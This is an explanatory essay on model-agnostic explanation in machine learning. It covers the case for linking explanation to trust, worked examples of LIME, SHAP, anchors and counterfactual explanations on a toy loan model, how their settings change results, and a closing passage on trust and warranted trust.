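# Whether Trustworthy Machine Learning Requires Model-Agnostic Explanation

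## The claim and the argument for it

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. A developer collects past cases with known answers, such as X-rays with diagnoses or loan applications with repayment records, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its outputs mostly match the answers. The finished function is the model. Given a new case, it returns a prediction, such as a category, a quantity or a probability. Developers usually keep some of the cases out of training to test the model. A standard measure of the model's quality is its test accuracy, the share of these cases it gets right.

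Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow. Molnar (2025) notes in *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, that a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications. A doctor or loan officer using such a model can see what it predicts but not why. Since about 2015, researchers have developed many techniques for explaining predictions after they are made, under the names "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning".

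In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that explanations should rely only on a model's inputs and outputs. They concluded that such explanations are "a key component in making machine learning more trustworthy", and ultimately more useful. People still disagree about how much trust depends on explanation of any kind. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) says that to induce trustworthiness "we first need explainability". *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper with almost fifty signatories, argues that explaining complex models to their users has failed to build trust, and that communities of experts should instead verify and certify what the models produce.

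### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Secrecy alone is enough to make a model a black box. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) reports that COMPAS, a score American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is its maker's trade secret. Complexity alone is also enough, since a company can publish every number in a large neural network without helping readers understand it. Afroogh and colleagues add that opacity depends on who is trying to understand the model, since engineers, doctors and patients can each fail to understand it in different ways.

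An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. The usual examples are short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees, and linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict test in which a person should be able to take the input and the model's numbers and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. By this test, a model's size matters as much as its type. A linear model with thousands of features fails, as does a very deep decision tree, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than either.

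Developers who want a readable model can therefore train only models of a simple kind. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains a model's behaviour after training. Some of these procedures are model-specific, meaning they use the internals of one kind of model. For example, a researcher can use the weights of an image-classifying neural network to calculate how strongly each pixel affects the output.

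A model-agnostic explanation uses only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internals, so the same procedure applies to any model. For example, an analyst can take a set of loan applications, shuffle the incomes at random among the applicants, run the model again and measure how much its error grows. A large increase suggests that the model depends on income. The analyst needs only to be able to run the model and to have the true answers for comparison.

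Shuffling gives a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour as a whole. A local explanation describes a single prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant. It is often a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the prediction. It can also be a counterfactual explanation, which presents a changed input, usually as close as possible to the original, for which the model would have decided differently, such as the same applicant with a slightly higher income. Another technique fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one either everywhere or only near one input.

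These categories overlap slightly. Logistic regression is a textbook interpretable model, yet, as Molnar notes, analysts have to process its coefficients after training before they can read them as odds. Still, the contrast between building a simple model and explaining a complex one is clear enough to argue about, and it is the subject of the 2016 paper.

### The 2016 position paper

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote for a workshop on human interpretability at a large machine learning conference in New York. They described using interpretable models as the prevailing solution at the time, but gave five reasons for separating the explanation from the model instead.

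The first is freedom in the choice of model. A short set of rules or a small decision tree can't cover the vocabulary needed to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, and words such as "not" also change the meaning of other words. Images and sound pose the same difficulty. If a separate procedure produces the explanation, the developer can use whatever model handles the data best.

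Explanations should also be free to vary, because people want different things from them. One user wants to know which part of an image supported a prediction, a developer looking for a bug wants to know what counted against it, and someone else wants to know what would have happened with different inputs. People also differ in how much detail they tolerate. The paper cites one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked patiently through 29,050. An interpretable model fixes the form of explanation, and often the amount of detail, in advance.

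A model-agnostic method can also state its explanation in ordinary words or patches of an image, whatever form of data the model uses. Modern language models turn words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so even a simple model trained on those numbers is unreadable.

The remaining two reasons are about running a system over time. Developers replace models often, and a team that relies on an interpretable model must retrain its users whenever it switches to another kind. With model-agnostic explanations, the team can change the model and keep presenting explanations in the same form. It can also compare two candidate models by explaining both in the same terms. Without such explanations, the comparison is hard when one model is a rule list and the other a tree, and harder when only one is readable.

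These five reasons are good, but they concern flexibility and convenience, not trust. Ribeiro and colleagues make the link to trust in the paper's introduction, where they write that a user's trust depends directly on how well the user can understand and predict the model's behaviour. So the conclusion about trustworthiness needs more support than the list provides.

The paper also acknowledges difficulties. A model may be too complex for any global explanation that a person could understand. Local explanations may contradict one another, since a flexible model can treat the same feature differently from case to case. A user's corrections are harder to feed back into a model when the explanation lies outside it. In some fields, people may need exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, so using a black box would be unacceptable or even illegal. The paper also accepts that an interpretable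 model may be the better choice when interpretability matters much more than accuracy, or when a simple model with a few well-chosen features is just as accurate.

### The argument in five premises

Ribeiro and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from their position paper and its longer companion, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The companion paper introduced LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate model to a black box's outputs near one input.

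1. Trust needs grounds, and test accuracy does not supply enough of them.
2. Knowing why a model predicts as it does supplies what is missing.
3. Using only interpretable models costs too much.
4. Explanations computed from inputs and outputs are true enough of the model.
5. People who receive such explanations rely on the model more wisely.

If all five hold, developers who want people to trust their models, and to be right to trust them, have a strong reason to provide model-agnostic explanations.

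The opening premise needs a distinction between trust, which is a person's willingness to depend on a model, and trustworthiness, which is whether the model deserves it. Ribeiro and colleagues also separate trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to put it into service, and they consider test accuracy an insufficient basis for the second. Test cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, so a flaw in that source can raise the score. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model could score well there by using the number and still be worthless for new patients. Molnar's *Introduction* to the same textbook mentions a whale detector that had learned quirks of the audio files instead of the whales' sounds, with no loss of accuracy on the test set.

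Lipton describes another gap, between what developers measure and what they want. A firm wants its hiring model to serve productivity, ethics and the law at once, but nobody knows how to write the last two as a formula to optimise. Lipton also raises the objection that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. The strength of the premise therefore depends on how much the test differs from real use, in its data or its aims, and the premise has little force where developers can match both.

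Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the basic idea behind the second premise in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*: when a goal is hard to measure, people can check whether the system's reasoning is sound instead. The companion paper describes a hypothetical model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor compares this list with medical knowledge of flu. The explanation is useful only because the doctor can make this comparison. Anyone can tell that an identification number is a bad reason for a diagnosis, but in a field where experts do not yet know which features ought to matter, a list of reasons gives them much less to check.

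The third premise concerns what is lost by using only interpretable models, and the sentiment example supports it best. The premise is weaker for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, such as credit or hospital records, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has since rejected it for high-stakes decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves say that interpretable models are as accurate as other models in some applications, and that people are then right to prefer them.

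The fourth concerns faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. In the companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues accept that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a full description of the model, and ask for faithfulness near the input in question. In an example from the position paper, they used LIME on a neural network that had judged the sentence "This is not bad." to be positive. The explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although, as they say, only the two words together were responsible. If deleting either word lowers the score, those weights are right about this sentence. But they are a poor guide to how the network treats "bad" elsewhere, and a reader who does not know this will wrongly conclude that the network generally counts "bad" as positive.

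Afroogh and colleagues turn the point into a dilemma. If the simple explanation matched the model completely, the model would not be a black box and would need no explaining. If the match is incomplete, the explanation is wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. This does not refute the premise, which is only that the explanation is "true enough"; a map that leaves out most of a city can still get a visitor to the station. But defenders of the premise must still say, for each use, how much error is tolerable and how anyone would detect it.

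The last premise is about whether people rely on a model appropriately, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance. Much of the literature makes the simpler assumption that explanations increase trust, which *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of user studies, discusses as the "explainability-trust hypothesis". More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. The survey credits Ribeiro and colleagues with recognizing this, because they also want explanations to show people when a prediction does not deserve trust. Their experiments, in which online workers used explanations to pick the better of two classifiers, are directly relevant to the premise. They also remark that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations, but this is not direct evidence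 of appropriate reliance, since people can accept bad recommendations too.

Even if all five premises are true, the argument has a gap. The first three support post-hoc explanation in general, including model-specific methods, and a developer with access to the model's internals might get a more accurate explanation by using them. The case for model-agnostic explanation therefore has to depend on the practical benefits of switching and comparing models easily, or on the fact that many people who need an explanation have no access to the internals.

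### Three readings of "key requirement"

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote "key component", and others have used stronger words. The claim that explanation is a key requirement of trustworthy machine learning can mean at least three things.

On the strong reading, no model is trustworthy without model-agnostic explanation. Statements nearly this strong are common, though they tend to be about interpretability in general. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, collects several, including an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that called opening algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step" towards trust. Shen argues the opposite, that being able to run a model at will and study its behaviour is enough. The strong reading needs the first two premises to hold absolutely, so that no amount of testing is enough and only reasons can supply what is missing. It also needs interpretable models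 to be untrustworthy without model-agnostic explanation, which the third premise does not show. A ten-line rule list that a hospital can read from top to bottom may have drawbacks that make it a poor choice, but it is no less trustworthy for lacking a model-agnostic explanation, and one such list is enough to refute a claim about all models. Premises 4 and 5 do not show that explanation is necessary, but they still matter here. If explanations from inputs and outputs were never faithful enough, the strong reading would imply that no model could be trustworthy.

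The moderate reading is that some uses need such explanation and others do not. For example, Guidotti and colleagues accept any black box for a program that only detects whether a picture contains a cat, if nothing important depends on the answer. The European Union's expert group on AI took a similar position on explanation in general in its 2019 guidelines. According to *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief from the think tank cep, the group asked for decisions to be as explainable as possible, depending on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

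For each use in question, this reading needs all five premises to hold at once. High stakes make the first premise more plausible, because a hidden flaw does more harm, but they also raise the standard that an explanation must meet under the fourth. The position paper's concession about law and ethics illustrates this conflict, because some of the people with the best claim to an explanation need an exact one. A defender of the moderate reading has to find uses in which testing leaves a serious gap, simple models perform badly, and an approximate explanation is still good enough to act on.

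The weak reading, that model-agnostic explanation helps, requires only that testing leave something worth learning and that the explanations be faithful enough, often enough, for some people to make better decisions with them. It does not need the third premise, since an explanation can help the user of a black box even if an interpretable model would have been the wiser choice. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the American standards agency that is now under revision, is compatible with both the weak and moderate readings. It lists being explainable and interpretable among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and adds that all seven rarely apply in every setting. It calls only one of them, being valid and reliable, a necessary condition.

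Ribeiro and colleagues claim less than that trust requires interpretability, although Lipton, writing for the same workshop, cited the companion paper among works that suggest this. His reading is understandable, because the companion paper opens by warning that people will not use a model they do not trust, and it ties trust directly to understanding. But it calls explaining predictions "an important aspect" of getting people to trust machine learning and use it effectively, and only "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible". It recommends inspecting explanations in addition to accuracy scores. The position paper promises to make machine learning "more trustworthy", which is a matter of degree. It also allows that where the law or ethics calls for exact explanations, a black box may be unacceptable even with a model-agnostic explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues could hardly accept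 that and also hold that the interpretable model used in its place is untrustworthy without an explanation from LIME.

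## How explanations are computed from inputs and outputs

Someone who can run a model but cannot look inside it can still learn about it by changing an input and watching how the output changes. Every model-agnostic explanation comes from such experiments. The methods differ in their choice of inputs and in how they summarize the results for people. Four of the best known are LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations.

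A very small model is enough to show how each one works. Suppose a lender records two facts about every applicant. A is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the applicant has no missed payments and 0 otherwise. The lender's model computes the score

$$f = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.4AB$$

and the lender approves every loan with a score above 0.6. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have no missed payments, and the two facts are independent, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of applicants.

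| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, missed payments | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Low income, no missed payments | 0.2 | Refuse |
| High income, missed payments | 0.5 | Refuse |
| High income, no missed payments | 0.9 | Approve |

The term 0.4AB is an interaction. A clean payment record adds 0.4 to a high earner's score and nothing to a low earner's, so no single number describes the record's effect. The task is to explain the approval of the applicant in the last row, who scored 0.9. An analyst studying a real black box would not have the formula and would have to work from scores and decisions like those in the table.

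### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues based LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near any one input.

The program first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are words in a text and superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) in an image. The program then makes many altered copies by randomly deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the black box on each copy. It weights each copy by how close it is to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation.

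*LIME*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, applies LIME to a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter gave the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. When words were deleted, the probability stayed at 99% in copies that kept "channel!" and fell to 17% in those that didn't. LIME therefore gave "channel!" a large weight and words such as "visit" a weight of zero. The filter classed another comment, "PSY is a good guy", as legitimate. Deleting words from it never changed the result, so every weight was zero.

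In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here f is the black box, G is a family of simple models, and g is one member of that family. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. With linear surrogates, L is a weighted squared error:

$$L=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

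Each z is an altered copy of the original in the form the black box accepts, and z′ is the same copy written as a list with a one for each part switched on and a zero for each part switched off. D is the copy's distance from the original, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The penalty Ω rules out any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients. In practice, the program picks K features and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

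The computing time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the black box, but not on the size of the training data. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

The loan model has only four possible inputs, so the analyst can try them all. A linear surrogate fitted to the four cases with equal weight is

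$$g = 0.10 + 0.50A + 0.20B$$

The coefficient of A is the average score of high earners (0.70) minus the average score of low earners (0.20). The coefficient of B is the same difference for payment records (0.55 minus 0.35). For the approved applicant, the surrogate gives 0.8 and the model gives 0.9. The surrogate is also off by 0.1 in every other case, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce the interaction between A and B.

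Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, even near the input. The parts of the input chosen for the explanation can also be the wrong ones. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches on and off cannot show why, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. The program can measure the surrogate's error on the altered copies and show it to the user. A high error would alert the loan analyst that the explanation is missing something. A low error does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful, because the copies contain only the kinds of change the program was set up to make.

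### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way for players to divide joint winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. Several researchers had applied his method to predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) made it the basis of SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

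To divide the gap, the analyst needs to know what the model would predict from only some of the features. Most models cannot run with blanks in the input. The usual solution is to fill the blanks with values from other cases, known as background data, and average the predictions. This defines a value function, which gives a number for every set S of known features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

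Here x with subscript S is the input's own values for the known features, and capital X is background values for the rest. If the background is the whole population of applicants, the loan model's average score is 0.45 when neither fact is known, 0.70 when only high income is known, 0.55 when only a clean record is known, and 0.90 when both are known.

The contribution of a feature now depends on when it joins. If income comes first it adds 0.25 (from 0.45 to 0.70), and the record then adds 0.20. If the record comes first it adds 0.10, and income then adds 0.35. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders, so income gets 0.30 and the record gets 0.15. Together they make up 0.45, exactly the gap between the applicant's 0.90 and the average. For d features the general formula is

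$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what feature i adds to the set S, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The main argument for dividing the gap in this way is mathematical. Lee (2022), in lecture slides, lists four conditions, or axioms, that a fair division should meet:

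- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four. Lundberg and Lee proved a related result for explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, a class that includes linear LIME. Within this class, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the numbers and a constant add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that a feature's number cannot fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of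 the other features. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three properties. For example, the loan surrogate violates local accuracy because it totals 0.8 for an applicant who scores 0.9.

These theorems guarantee a unique way to divide the gap only after someone has fixed the value function. They don't determine which background data to use or how to fill in the values of omitted features, so two analysts can satisfy every axiom and still give the same applicant different numbers.

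Exact computation is expensive because the number of sets doubles with each feature. The loan model has four sets, a model with 20 features has about a million, and one with 30 has over a billion. Kernel SHAP, the new model-agnostic method in Lundberg and Lee's paper, avoids this by trying only a sample of the sets. It fits a weighted linear surrogate as LIME does, but replaces LIME's proximity weights with

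$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly. In the loan example, the two shares must therefore total 0.45. Income alone raises the score by 0.25 and the record alone raises it by 0.10, for a total of 0.35. Least squares splits the remaining 0.10 equally, so the shares are again 0.30 for income and 0.15 for the record.

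Even so, the model has to run many times. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained 9,000 predictions on a credit dataset with ten features. They used 100 background cases and up to 1,024 sets of features for each prediction, so each explanation required up to about 100,000 model inputs. The whole run took about 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S processor.

### Anchors

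A list of weights, such as LIME's for the sentence "This is not bad.", doesn't show how far it applies beyond the original input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weights with a rule that includes its own conditions. In this example, the rule is that if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always classify it as positive. The rule makes no prediction for sentences missing either word.

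Two quantities describe a rule R:

$$\mathrm{prec}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z|R)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[R(z)\bigr]$$

Here f is the model's decision, not its score, and D is a distribution of altered inputs. Among the inputs that satisfy the rule, precision is the share for which the model makes the same decision as for x. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The analyst sets a minimum precision τ, which is 0.95 in the paper, and the program looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those with a precision of at least τ.

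The program can only estimate precision by sampling, so it accepts a rule when the precision is at least τ with high probability. It starts from an empty rule that applies to everything and adds one condition at a time. After each round it keeps the ten most precise candidates it has found, and it uses most of its model runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart. The search always ends, because a rule that repeats every feature of the input is a valid but useless anchor. The search took a few seconds to a few minutes for the examples in the paper. *MAnchors* (2025) tries to shorten the search by reusing earlier rules, with the same goal of maximum coverage above a precision threshold.

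In the loan example, the rule "high income" has a precision of 0.5, since the lender refuses half of the high earners. "No missed payments" also has a precision of 0.5. Together, the two conditions have a precision of 1 and cover a quarter of applicants, so they form the anchor. A refused low earner gets a shorter anchor, "low income", which has a precision of 1 and covers half of all applicants.

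Anchors for real models vary in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of 400 decision trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan for one borrower, but the rule for another, with a score between 649 and 699, also had to include the size of the loan. A different model predicted whether people earned over 50,000 dollars, and gave one man a probability of 57%. Almost any change to his record would have reversed that prediction, and his anchor needed nine of the twelve recorded facts. The anchor showed little more than that the case was close to the boundary, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

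At the other extreme, two rules from an earlier version of the method together described 65% of the cases in the same income dataset with high precision (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Nothing Else Matters*). Local explanations can therefore cover a large part of a model's behaviour.

The 2018 paper also used simulated users to test how well each kind of explanation carries over to new cases. Across three datasets and three types of model, anchors correctly predicted the model's decision in 93% to 99.7% of the new cases they covered. Users who applied LIME's weights to every new case were right in 66% to 81%. This comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage, because its explanations were never meant for distant cases, while the average anchor covered between 1% and 29% of new cases. But it supports the complaint about weights, because LIME's users have no simple way of knowing which new cases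 the weights apply to.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. The explanation does not describe how the model works, which they consider an advantage because they want explanations that help people act. They argue separately for using such explanations under European data protection law.

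They turn the search into a minimisation. For an original input x and a desired output y′, the program looks for the input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term is small when the model's output is near the desired one, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The program solves for x′, raises λ to give the squared term more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to the desired one. Starting the search from different random points can produce several different counterfactuals, which may be more useful to the person than the single nearest one.

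Wachter and colleagues ran this search on neural networks with a standard training algorithm that follows gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. Programs normally calculate gradients from a network's internals, so this implementation was not strictly model-agnostic. The explanation itself is model-agnostic, because anyone who can run the model can look for counterfactuals by trial and error and check a proposed one by entering it into the model.

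The approved loan applicant has two nearest counterfactuals, either of which alone leads to refusal. With a low income the score would be 0.2, and with missed payments it would be 0.5. Counterfactuals are more practical for refused applicants. A high earner with missed payments needs only a clean record for approval, while a low earner with missed payments needs both a high income and a clean record.

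A counterfactual shows that the features it changes matter to the model, but it is not evidence that the other features don't. Wachter and colleagues point out that if one of their counterfactuals changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but that race may still have played a part when the counterfactual changes only the person's exam score. The method also treats features as if people could change them one at a time. In real life, someone whose income rises may also have a new job and be several years older, and the model might respond to those changes too. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build, and they note that a counterfactual can describe a more realistic future by changing income and career together.

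### Four answers about one applicant

| Method | Question about the applicant | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | How much higher is the average score when each fact holds? | Income 0.50, record 0.20 |
| SHAP | How much of the gap above the average score belongs to each fact? | Income 0.30, record 0.15 |
| Anchors | Which facts are enough for approval? | Both together |
| Counterfactuals | What is the smallest change that would lead to refusal? | Losing either one |

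All four answers correctly describe the same model. They look inconsistent only if the reader takes each one as a measure of "importance".

The first two rows differ partly because the surrogate's coefficient for income measures the whole step from low to high, while SHAP measures from the average. Half of applicants have a high income, so the average lies halfway up that step. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average. Applying this to the surrogate halves its coefficients to 0.25 and 0.10. The remaining 0.05 in each SHAP value is half of the 0.1 by which the surrogate falls short of the applicant's true score.

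Mixing up the questions can lead to bad decisions. A missed payment would lower the applicant's score from 0.90 to 0.5, and the lender would refuse the loan. But if the applicant subtracts the payment record's SHAP value of 0.15 from 0.90, the result is 0.75, well above the threshold, and a missed payment seems harmless. The SHAP value is misleading here because it averages the payment record's effect when the model is given the applicant's income and its effect when it is not, while an applicant with a high income would lose the full 0.4. The counterfactual gives the applicant the right warning, but it would be a poor summary for a developer who wants to know which feature influences the score more, because it treats income and the payment record as equally influential.

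With larger models the answers can diverge much further. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proves that without limits on a model's complexity, common explanations of one prediction may reveal nothing about its predictions on other inputs.

### Choices the user must make

Each method also leaves some settings to its user, and these can change the explanation while the model stays the same.

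In LIME, the width σ of the neighbourhood determines how much distant cases count, and so whether the explanation describes applicants in general or one particular applicant. Suppose the loan analyst gives the approved applicant a weight of 1, cases that differ in one fact a weight of 1/4, and the case that differs in both a weight of 1/16. The coefficients rise from 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.62 and 0.32. As the weights on the other cases shrink towards zero, the coefficients approach 0.70 and 0.40, the amounts this applicant would lose if only one fact changed.

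For tabular data, the standard Python version of LIME sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar knows of no good justification for this default and gives a single-feature example in which changing the width reverses the sign of the feature's effect. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that the default is too wide to count as local. A narrower width relies more on samples near the input, but an unusual input may have few of them, because LIME draws its samples for tables around the centre of the training data, not around the input. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that with enough samples the coefficients converge to values given by an explicit formula, which depends on LIME's settings as well as the model. Drawing more samples therefore removes random noise but not the influence of the settings.

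SHAP values depend on the background data with which the input is compared. If the analyst compares the approved applicant only with other high earners, income gets 0 and the payment record gets 0.20. If the analyst compares the applicant with a single applicant who has a low income and missed payments, the values are 0.50 and 0.20, which happen to match the surrogate's coefficients. A lender explaining why this applicant did better than the typical one should use the whole population, and a lender explaining why this high earner did better than others should use high earners. For this reason, *OperatorSHAP* (2026), on models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution. It also warns that zero, a common baseline, can be physically invalid for a quantity such as density.

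The analyst must also decide whether the filled-in values have to fit the known ones. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they represent an absent feature. Marginal versions fill in values without regard to the known ones, while conditional versions use values that fit them. The two agree when the features are independent, as in the loan example. But suppose high income and a clean record always went together. The marginal method would run the model on high earners with missed payments, who would not exist, and give income 0.25 and the record 0.10. The conditional method would give each 0.175, since each fact would imply the other. The marginal result is closer to the model's formula, and the conditional result is closer to the population. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but Kernel SHAP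 assumes the features are independent to make the calculation manageable.

Chance also affects the explanation, because programs usually draw a small sample of background cases. Hwang and colleagues explained one loan refusal twice with the same model and procedure. The top three factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, current account and credit history in the second. An applicant who received only one of these lists could not know that the other was equally legitimate.

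Anchors depend on the data in a similar way. If 24 out of 25 applicants had no missed payments, "high income" alone would have a precision of 0.96 and pass the usual threshold. It would also cover more applicants than the longer rule, so the explanation would omit the payment record even though the model still used it.

In a counterfactual search, the distance function determines which changes count as small. The approved loan applicant's two counterfactuals tie only because the analyst treats a change in income and a change in payment record as equally large. Wachter and colleagues show this effect in a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average, using the plain squared distance and restricting race to its two recorded values. For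 a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search returned an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grades cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades counted as a short distance.

Their preferred distance divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, and adds up the results:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

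The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the data from their median. With this distance, the student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the answer easier to state. A change that is common in the data can still be impossible for a particular person, so the user may have to exclude some features or penalize changes to them more heavily.

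An explanation that uses fewer features is easier to read but leaves more out. If the analyst limits LIME to one feature for the loan model, the surrogate keeps income and becomes 0.2 + 0.5A. It predicts 0.7 for the approved applicant, which is on the correct side of the approval threshold, but it doesn't show that one missed payment would have led to a rejection. SHAP computes a value for every feature, but users often see only the top-ranked ones, whose values no longer add up to the gap. With anchors, the user sets the required precision instead of the number of features, and the program adds as many conditions as it needs to reach that precision. Lowering the required precision from 0.95 to 0.5 would let "high income" alone explain the approval, but that explanation would be wrong for half of the people it covered.

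## Trust, trustworthiness and what testing can show

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals describe what a model does with its inputs without using the true answers. An analyst can compute all four for a loan approval without knowing whether any borrower repaid, so the explanations alone cannot show that the model predicts well. Test accuracy is measured against the true answers, but the first premise of the argument for model-agnostic explanation is that test accuracy still doesn't give people enough grounds for trust. Whether that is right depends on what trust is and how much a good test can show.

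### Trust as an expectation

A loan officer who acts on a model's credit score takes a risk, because the score may be wrong and the borrower may default. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of trust on this kind of risk. By this definition, people trust a model if they believe it will keep to some contract and accept that they will suffer if it does not. The contract can be any behaviour they expect of the model, written down or not, such as being accurate, not discriminating by race, or keeping personal data private.

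A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep to that contract. A bank can therefore have good reason to trust a model to rank borrowers by risk but none to trust it to treat two ethnic groups alike. Trustworthiness also depends on context, since a medical model may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. They also warn against counting agreement with an accurate model as appropriate reliance. A person who accepts everything such a model recommends will usually be right, but will also accept all its mistakes. Philosophers disagree about whether trust needs an "extra factor" beyond reliance, a debate that Durán and a co-author survey. The contract-based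 definition does not settle that debate, but it is precise enough for asking what a test can show.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers could check this by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model worse, and measuring again. If trust doesn't fall, it was unwarranted. For example, trust in a medical program because of its polished interface is unwarranted, even if the program is excellent, because that trust would continue after the program's predictions got worse.

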